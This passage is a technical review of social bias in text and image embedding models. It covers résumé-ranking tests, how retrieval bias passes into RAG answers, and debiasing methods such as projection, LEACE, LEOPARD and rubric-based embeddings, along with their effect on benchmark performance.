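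The researchers put a name at the top of each résumé. The surname was always Williams, which is about equally common among Black and White Americans, and the first name was one of 20 for each combination of race and gender. For each job description, they selected the 10% of résumés from the same occupation with the highest cosine similarity to it. They then tested statistically whether the groups appeared equally often among those selected. With three models and nine occupations, each comparison has 27 tests.

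| Groups compared | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Male and female names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White male and White female names | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| White female and Black female names | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Black female and Black male names | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White male and Black male names | 100% | 0% | 0% |

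Black men did worst, losing to White men in all 27 tests. The figures in the first row can't be exactly right, because 8.6% of 27 isn't a whole number. The overall advantage for male names is also hard to reconcile with the separate comparisons among White and Black applicants, since female names won more often in both. Each comparison has its own pool of résumés and therefore its own cutoff, but that may not explain the reversal.

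The results don't follow occupational stereotypes. Female names had an advantage only for engineers, sales workers, and marketing and sales managers, although women make up 15.4% of the engineers in the study's US employment figures. Wilson and Caliskan conclude that the models treat White and male names as a default, whatever the job. The study is therefore good evidence that a name can change a ranking, but not that a stereotyped association, such as the one between "nurse" and "she", can change it.

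Cutting the résumés down to a name and a job title raised the share of gender tests with a significant difference from 63.0% to 85.2%. The name makes up more of a short text, so it has more influence on the vector. All of the increase came from tests that favoured female names. In the race tests, shortening the résumés lowered the share favouring White names to 62.9% and raised the share favouring Black names to 33.3%.

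The result also depended on how common the names were. In the main tests, the White names were about 5.5 times as frequent in a large text collection as the Black male names, to reflect the sizes of the two populations. When the names were equally frequent, the result reversed, and Black names were favored in 51.9% of the tests and White names in 22.2%. Much of the apparent racial bias may therefore be a preference for common names. A Black applicant with a rare name would still be at a disadvantage, but reducing racial stereotypes in the vectors might not fix the ranking.

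The percentages also don't measure the size of the gaps. In the race and gender tests, every résumé appears under 80 different names, so the 20 teachers' résumés become 1,600 versions. The significance test treats the selected versions as independent, although many share the same text. With so many versions, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

### From retrieved documents to written answers

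Many AI systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an LLM writes an answer using retrieved documents. The LLM could weaken or strengthen the bias of the search results. *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (Kim, Springer and colleagues, 2025) tested this by changing the embedding model's bias and measuring the bias of the answers.

The study's gender test has 145 questions for which either a man or a woman could be a correct answer, such as a request for a famous athlete who broke several records. The political test has 200 questions, each with a liberal and a conservative answer. The gender bias score is the share of documents or answers about women minus the share about men, and the political bias score is the conservative share minus the liberal share. Both range from −1 to 1. The embedding model's bias, $E_b$, is this score computed on the top document retrieved for each question.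 Because $E_b$ measures what the model retrieves rather than the associations in its vectors, the study doesn't test whether an association score predicts retrieval.

The main embedding model was GTE-base, which has 109 million parameters and started with bias scores of −0.25 for gender and −0.43 for politics. Kim and colleagues continued its contrastive training, using documents about women or with conservative views as matches and the opposite documents as non-matches. In most runs, they either trained only the last few layers or averaged the new weights with the old ones, so the model would keep its general abilities. They made 60 versions for each test, chose 20 that covered the full range of bias, and paired each with six LLMs.

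For every LLM, the bias of the answers, $R_b$, rose roughly linearly with the bias of the embedding model:

$$R_b = s\,E_b + L_b + \varepsilon$$

The sensitivity $s$ is the share of the embedding model's bias that reaches the answers, $L_b$ is the LLM's bias without documents, and $\varepsilon$ covers other effects, such as irrelevant documents. For example, with $s$ = 0.8, $L_b$ = −0.4 and $\varepsilon$ = 0, balanced retrieval ($E_b$ = 0) still leaves a bias of −0.4 in the answers. The answers are balanced only when $E_b$ is 0.5, so the embedding model must be biased in the opposite direction from the LLM.

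The largest LLM, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, had a gender bias of −0.64 with the original embedding model and 0 with a version of that model whose own bias was 0.32. A small embedding model could offset the bias of an LLM more than 3,000 times its size. The political results varied more between LLMs. In the table, sensitivity is a rough estimate from two points, the original embedding model and the version that balanced the answers. Retrieval quality is nDCG@1, a score for the top result, on seven standard datasets.

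| LLM | Political bias with original embedding model | $E_b$ that balances the answers | Estimated sensitivity | Retrieval quality at that $E_b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.481 |
| Llama 70B | −0.50 | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.503 |
| Llama 405B | −0.47 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.513 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.486 |
| Gemma 27B | −0.02 | −0.22 | 0.10 | 0.526 |

The original embedding model scored 0.526 on retrieval. Scores fell most for the Llama 8B and Mistral versions, which needed the largest change. For gender, scores changed negligibly, staying between 0.519 and 0.528. Kim and colleagues also tried strengthening the "female" component of the query vectors without retraining, but this lowered the score to 0.419 or less.

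On political questions, the larger Llama models passed on more of the retrieval bias. Kim and colleagues suspect that larger models follow the supplied documents more closely. The trend doesn't hold for gender, where the same estimate is about 1 for all three Llama models. The political scores for documents are approximate. They come from an LLM judge that agreed with human annotators 60% of the time, though the annotators agreed with each other only 64% of the time.

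Real systems usually retrieve several documents. In *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) controlled the group composition at each position in the results and found that a weighted sum of the biases at all positions approximates the bias of the answers. The weighted sum predicted the bias of new combinations in 17 of 24 settings. Each position mattered less as the number of documents grew, and some positions had negative weights, so a document about a woman in one of those positions made the answers slightly more male.

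### Whether better embedding models pass on more

Ghate and colleagues conclude that larger and better image-text models pass on more bias, but their main evidence is a comparison of two CLIP models. For images of White women, the correlation between associations and retrieved words was 0.78 in the small model and 0.88 in the large one. In the baseline check with pleasant and unpleasant images, the correlation rose from 0.80 to as much as 0.88. Since the baseline correlation rose almost as much, the larger model may just be less noisy. They also cite the earlier study of 131 CLIP models as evidence that bias grows with scale, but that study found no significant effect of parameter count.

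The résumé study can't show whether better models produce more biased rankings, because its three models share a base model and had similar benchmark scores. In the hiring benchmark of Jouanneau and colleagues, better models tended to be less one-sided, but this trend was mostly due to one weak model family.

*Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (Tang, Deas and colleagues, 2026) compares five embedding models, most of them chosen for high MTEB scores, with BM25, a much simpler method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. In one experiment, an LLM wrote 3,723 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning queries about the same news stories. All six methods returned more articles that matched the query's political lean. The difference was about twice as large for BM25 and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large as for the other four models. In another experiment,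 all six ranked the right answer to a health question lower when the question was in African American Language than when it was in White Mainstream English.

BM25 has no vectors or learned stereotypes, so unequal results can come from word choice alone. Replacing an embedding model with a simpler method therefore won't necessarily make search fairer. But vocabulary doesn't fully explain the gaps, which remained largely intact after the researchers controlled for differences in wording. *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also found that changing demographic details in queries led to fairness violations in retrieval in 28.5% of cases, most often when the detail was race.

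One study suggests that more capable models could become less neutral. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (2026) tested eight retrievers on questions with several valid answers and found that they favoured passages containing the answer they had memorized. The effect was larger in models with more knowledge. The study covers facts rather than social groups, but a similar preference in a search for a famous scientist or athlete would favour the people who appear most often in the training text.

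## Whether bias can be removed without losing performance

Removing a model's stereotypes should lower its benchmark scores if it needs them to represent meaning well, and leave the scores about the same if they are incidental. Measuring the same model before and after this one change is closer to a causal test than comparing published models. But the test only works if the method removes the whole stereotype and leaves everything else intact, and both are difficult.

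### Subtracting the gender direction

The oldest method comes from the paper that introduced concept directions, Bolukbasi and colleagues' *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016). For a word vector $v$ and a gender direction $g$ of length 1, the debiased vector is

$$v' = v - (v \cdot g)\,g$$

The dot product $v \cdot g$ is the word's position on the gender line, so the formula subtracts the word's gender component and keeps the rest. In a two-dimensional example, the first number is gender (positive for female) and the second is everything else. If "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8) and $g$ is (1, 0), then $v \cdot g$ is 0.6 and the new vector is (0, 0.8). Its cosine with a female term at (1, 0) falls from 0.6 to 0, and its cosine with a male term at (−1, 0) rises from −0.6 to 0.

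The formula would also erase the difference between "mother" at (0.7, 0.7) and "father" at (−0.7, 0.7), since both would become (0, 0.7). Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore exempted words that are gendered by definition. They also asked people to judge the embedding's analogies. Before debiasing, "midwife is to doctor" received ten votes as biased and "nurse is to surgeon" received nine. Afterwards the highest count was eight, for "hostess" and "bartender", and many of the other analogies on the list contained a word that names a gender, such as "salesman". Scores on word similarity tests did not fall, so debiasing seemed to have removed the stereotypes without reducing performance.

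### Stereotyped groups that survive

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that most of the stereotyped structure was still there. They took the 500 most female and 500 most male words in the original embedding, excluding words gendered by definition, and clustered them into two groups. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others. The table includes a second method, GN-GloVe, which trains new vectors and concentrates gender in the last number of each, which users can then drop.

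| Test | Before projection | After projection | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words grouped by their original gender bias | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Gender bias predicted correctly by the classifier | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation between a profession's original bias and its number of male neighbours | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

The projection formula explains why so little changed. For two debiased words $v'$ and $w'$,

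$$v' \cdot w' = v \cdot w - (v \cdot g)(w \cdot g)$$

Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have a cosine similarity of 0.60 and a gender component of 0.2 each. Removing that component lowers their dot product by only 0.04, and their cosine similarity, which adjusts for the shorter vectors, falls to 0.58. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program that screens résumés could learn to use such groups without seeing a pronoun.

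Some of the associations that survive are not stereotypes. The female list includes "breastfeeding" and the male list includes "training camp", so an algorithm could sort many of the words by subject. But the embedding had kept most of its stereotypes, so the earlier similarity scores were clearly not evidence that an embedding can perform well without them.

One reason is that gender rarely occupies a single direction. In *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026), a classifier using only BERT's most informative dimension identified gender with over 77% accuracy, but a classifier using all the other dimensions was still over 92% accurate. In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained a linear classifier on CLIP's vectors for face images and removed the direction it had used. Accuracy for gender fell from 94.7% to 92.9% after they removed one direction,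 67.7% after five and 59.3% after ten. Removing ten directions for age lowered gender accuracy further, to 55.5%, so erasing one attribute can also erase another.

### What LEACE guarantees

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to remove all the linear information about a concept in one step. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of a vector's numbers, so a group's average score is the score of its average vector. If women's and men's biographies have the same average vector, every linear classifier gives both groups the same average score. The paper proved that linear classifiers cannot achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, for any of the usual training losses, if and only if the groups' average vectors are equal.

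LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the vectors, and $W$ is the whitening step, which also corrects for anisotropy. $P$ projects onto the direction that separates the two groups in the whitened space, and $W^{+}$ reverses the whitening. For two groups, LEACE removes only one dimension. Repeated removal takes many rounds because a classifier's weights needn't point along the difference between the two groups' averages.

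The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers. Suppose half the women in a dataset have a value of −1 on some line, the other half have 1, and all the men have 0. Both groups average 0, but a rule based on distance from 0 separates them perfectly. Real embeddings contain a lot of such information. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) trained small neural networks to predict gender from BERT's vectors for biographies. The networks were 99.4% accurate before LEACE and 98.6% accurate after it.

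The loss in accuracy is correspondingly small. When Belrose and colleagues predicted professions from biographies, erasure lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. It also reduced the gap between the shares of women and men in the same profession who were classified correctly, from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the profession classifier on the erased vectors, the gap rose to 0.158, so about two thirds of the improvement disappeared.

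### Why erasing gender can cost information about jobs

Some loss is unavoidable if the task is related to the concept. Suppose the vectors of nurses have the average $n$ and those of everyone else have the average $o$, with no difference between women and men in the same job. If 20% of the women and 5% of the men are nurses, the averages for women and men differ by

$$(0.20 - 0.05)(n - o) = 0.15\,(n - o)$$

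LEACE has to reduce this difference to zero. It can do so by making $n$ equal to $o$, but then a linear classifier can't recognize nurses. Otherwise, it has to introduce a difference between women and men in the same job. He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict arises in any yes-or-no task that is statistically related to a two-group attribute. The conflict may also explain why the gap within professions returned after retraining.

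Their alternative equalizes the averages separately within each task category. A vector can then still indicate that someone is a nurse, and therefore probably a woman, but it gives linear classifiers no further information about gender. In a test on detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, with the presence of a chest tube as the sensitive attribute, the method recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier had lost through LEACE. The researchers tested only image embeddings, but the proof applies to text as well. A drop in performance after erasing gender can therefore result from real employment patterns in the data, even if the model doesn't need the stereotype.

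Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, LEOPARD, goes further than LEACE by looking for a projection that makes the groups' whole vector distributions match as closely as possible, not just their averages. The table shows the version that applies LEACE first. For GloVe, usefulness is the correlation with human similarity ratings, and for BERT it is the accuracy of profession prediction.

| Vectors | Treatment | Dimensions left | Gender predicted correctly | Usefulness |
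|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, single words | None | 300 | 100% | 0.70 |
| GloVe, single words | LEACE | 298 | 96.3% | 0.69 |
| GloVe, single words | LEOPARD | 125 | 51.8% | 0.64 |
| BERT, biographies | None | 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| BERT, biographies | LEACE | 767 | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| BERT, biographies | LEOPARD | 250 | 59.7% | 70.1% |
| BERT, biographies | LEOPARD | 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |

Guessing would identify gender correctly about 50% of the time in GloVe and 53.5% in the biographies. Performance on word similarity holds up fairly well when almost all gender information is removed, although the test has only 196 word pairs. Profession prediction gets much worse, partly because professions are related to gender and partly because deleting hundreds of dimensions would damage any embedding.

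Researchers can separate these causes by removing the same number of random directions as a control. Belrose and colleagues did this for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. Erasing part-of-speech information throughout the language model LLaMA 7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. This is strong evidence that the model's predictions depend on part-of-speech information. A similar control for gender would show how much of LEOPARD's performance loss comes from removing gender information itself.

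### Keeping "mother" and changing "nurse"

"Mother" is female by definition, while "nurse" is only stereotypically associated with women. An embedding that has lost gender definitions can't distinguish a text about mothers from one about fathers, so the ideal method would remove only the stereotypes. LEOPARD doesn't attempt this. It labels each GloVe word by its position on the gender line, which doesn't separate definitions from stereotypes.

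Several methods try to separate gender that is part of a word's definition from gender stereotypes. Projection debiasing and GN-GloVe use lists of words gendered by definition, and others train classifiers to find the two kinds of gender separately. *GKnow* (2026) describes the two as entangled in language models and cites an earlier finding that bias mitigation can damage factual knowledge about gender. For languages with grammatical gender, *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) warns that if social stereotypes contaminate the estimated grammatical direction, removing that direction can also erase meaningful gender differences between occupation words.

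The SemBias test measures both bias and performance. A good embedding should complete the analogy "he is to she" with word pairs that differ in gender by definition, not with stereotyped pairs. The method in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) scored better than the original embedding on this test. The paper also found that two methods acting directly on the difference between "he" and "she" don't reduce the correlations between stereotyped words, which agrees with Gonen and Goldberg.

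Projection and GN-GloVe preserve similarity scores and the gender that is part of a word's definition, but they leave most of the stereotyped groups intact. LEOPARD breaks up the groups but doesn't protect definitional gender. The problem is harder for sentence embedding models. A developer can exempt the word "mother" from debiasing, but "My mother is a nurse" has a single vector that combines the gender in the definition of "mother" with the stereotype about nurses. Changing the training may work better than editing the vectors, since Luo and Glass's entailment classifiers recognized that an aunt is a woman without strongly linking women to certain jobs.

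### Replacing the embedding with chosen criteria

In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) build a new embedding from criteria that matter for the decision, instead of removing gender from a general embedding. They tested this approach on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which included essays, résumés, transcripts and letters of recommendation.

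A simple model predicted the applicants' gender from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large vectors with an AUC of 99.6%. Replacing names, pronouns and other explicit signs of gender before embedding the documents lowered the AUC only to 81.3%. The researchers then worked with admissions staff on a list of 396 criteria, such as coursework, grades and work experience, and had GPT-5 models score every application on each. Predicting gender from these scores gave an AUC of 61.7%.

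To find out how this affects decisions, they took the admissions officers' scores as the truth and added an artificial advantage, raising men's scores and lowering women's by $b$ points on average. They trained models on the altered scores and compared the predictions for male and female versions of the same application. In theory the difference is

$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_0 + 2b\,\Delta$$

where $\text{bias}_0$ is the difference without the artificial advantage and $\Delta$ measures how clearly the vectors reveal whether a version is male or female. For the general embedding $\text{bias}_0$ was −0.64 and $\Delta$ was 0.91, so with $b$ = 2.5 the male version gains about 3.9 points, on a scale where most applicants score between 10 and 17. If the model then admitted the top 20%, it would admit almost no women. The model trained on the criteria showed practically no difference between the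 versions, and its admitted classes had the highest average true scores at every level of bias.

The criteria predicted the original scores better than the general embedding did, but predicted the altered scores less well. Someone who knew only the altered scores would conclude that removing gender had reduced performance. The same could happen on a benchmark whose labels contain stereotypes. However, the comparison favours the criteria, because the officers whose scores are treated as correct work for the programme whose staff helped choose the criteria.

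The main drawback is a loss of generality. Developing the criteria takes time and expert knowledge, and a list made for one master's programme can't be used to search the web or cluster news articles. The criteria also don't prevent every kind of unfairness. When the researchers rewarded economics, business and engineering degrees, which more men than women had, the quality of the admitted class fell as the reward grew, because those degrees were among the criteria. The method shows that one decision can be made without an embedding full of information about gender, but it doesn't show that a general-purpose model could do without that information.

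### Benchmark scores before and after removal

*The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) has the most relevant MTEB results. It used LEACE to erase a text's source or language from its embedding. The researchers fitted one eraser to newspaper articles and summaries of congressional bills, and another to Wikipedia and LexisNexis summaries of court cases. They then tested both erasers on MTEB tasks with two sentence embedding models. One of these, MiniLM (all-MiniLM-L6-v2), is the lowest-ranked model in Uriot's sample. The reported scores are averages over five legal retrieval tasks (nDCG@10) and eight similarity tasks (Spearman correlation).

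| Model and tasks | Original | After erasing newspaper or bill | After erasing Wikipedia or LexisNexis |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM, legal retrieval | 0.502 | 0.502 | 0.506 |
| E5-base-v2, legal retrieval | 0.538 | 0.537 | 0.539 |
| MiniLM, similarity | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| E5-base-v2, similarity | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

Removing an irrelevant attribute can even improve performance. After LEACE removed language information from the embeddings of Swiss court summaries, multilingual E5-large ranked the German or Italian counterpart first in 82.6% of cases, up from 17.5%. But a different method, deleting the direction of greatest variation, lowered MiniLM's score on one legal task from 0.864 to 0.012. The same deletion hardly affected MiniLM on American court cases, so the drop may come from applying the direction to new texts.

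The MTEB results show that one linear attribute, a text's source, can be removed from embeddings with almost no loss of performance. They don't show that the same is true of gender, because a text's source is not a social group. No 2025 or 2026 study appears to report MTEB scores before and after erasing a gender or racial stereotype from several sentence embedding models. Kim and colleagues came closest. Their fine-tuning reversed the gender bias in a retriever's results with hardly any change in retrieval quality, but it changed whether the retrieved documents were about women or men, not which jobs the model associates with them.

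Comparisons with other kinds of model are also limited. In *IndicFairFace* (2026), removing geographical bias about India from image-text models changed accuracy by less than 1% for most models across 35 benchmarks. Many of these benchmarks test recognition of things like cars and aircraft, for which people's regional origin is irrelevant. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) found that repeatedly removing gender directions affects performance differently depending on the language model. An overfitted model improved, an underfitted one lost useful information, and BERT had no severe loss. Removing race directions in the same way lowered accuracy without reducing overall bias.

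Even a perfect removal experiment would only partly explain why capability and bias rise together. If scores stayed the same after the bias was removed, the model wouldn't need its stereotypes to perform well, but they could still be a by-product of learning meaning. Training data and objectives could also set the level of bias.

A drop in performance would be just as hard to interpret, because the method may have damaged other information, the task may be related to gender, or the benchmark's labels may be stereotyped. A lower bias score after removal is also weak evidence that the bias is gone if the test uses the direction the method deleted.

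A better experiment would remove bias from weak and strong models in the same way, remove random directions as a control, and check whether stronger models lose more performance. To test whether learning meaning produces stereotypes, researchers would have to intervene during training. They could train otherwise identical sentence embedding models on original and balanced text, as *CLIP the Bias* did with image-text data, and compare their MTEB scores and remaining stereotypes.
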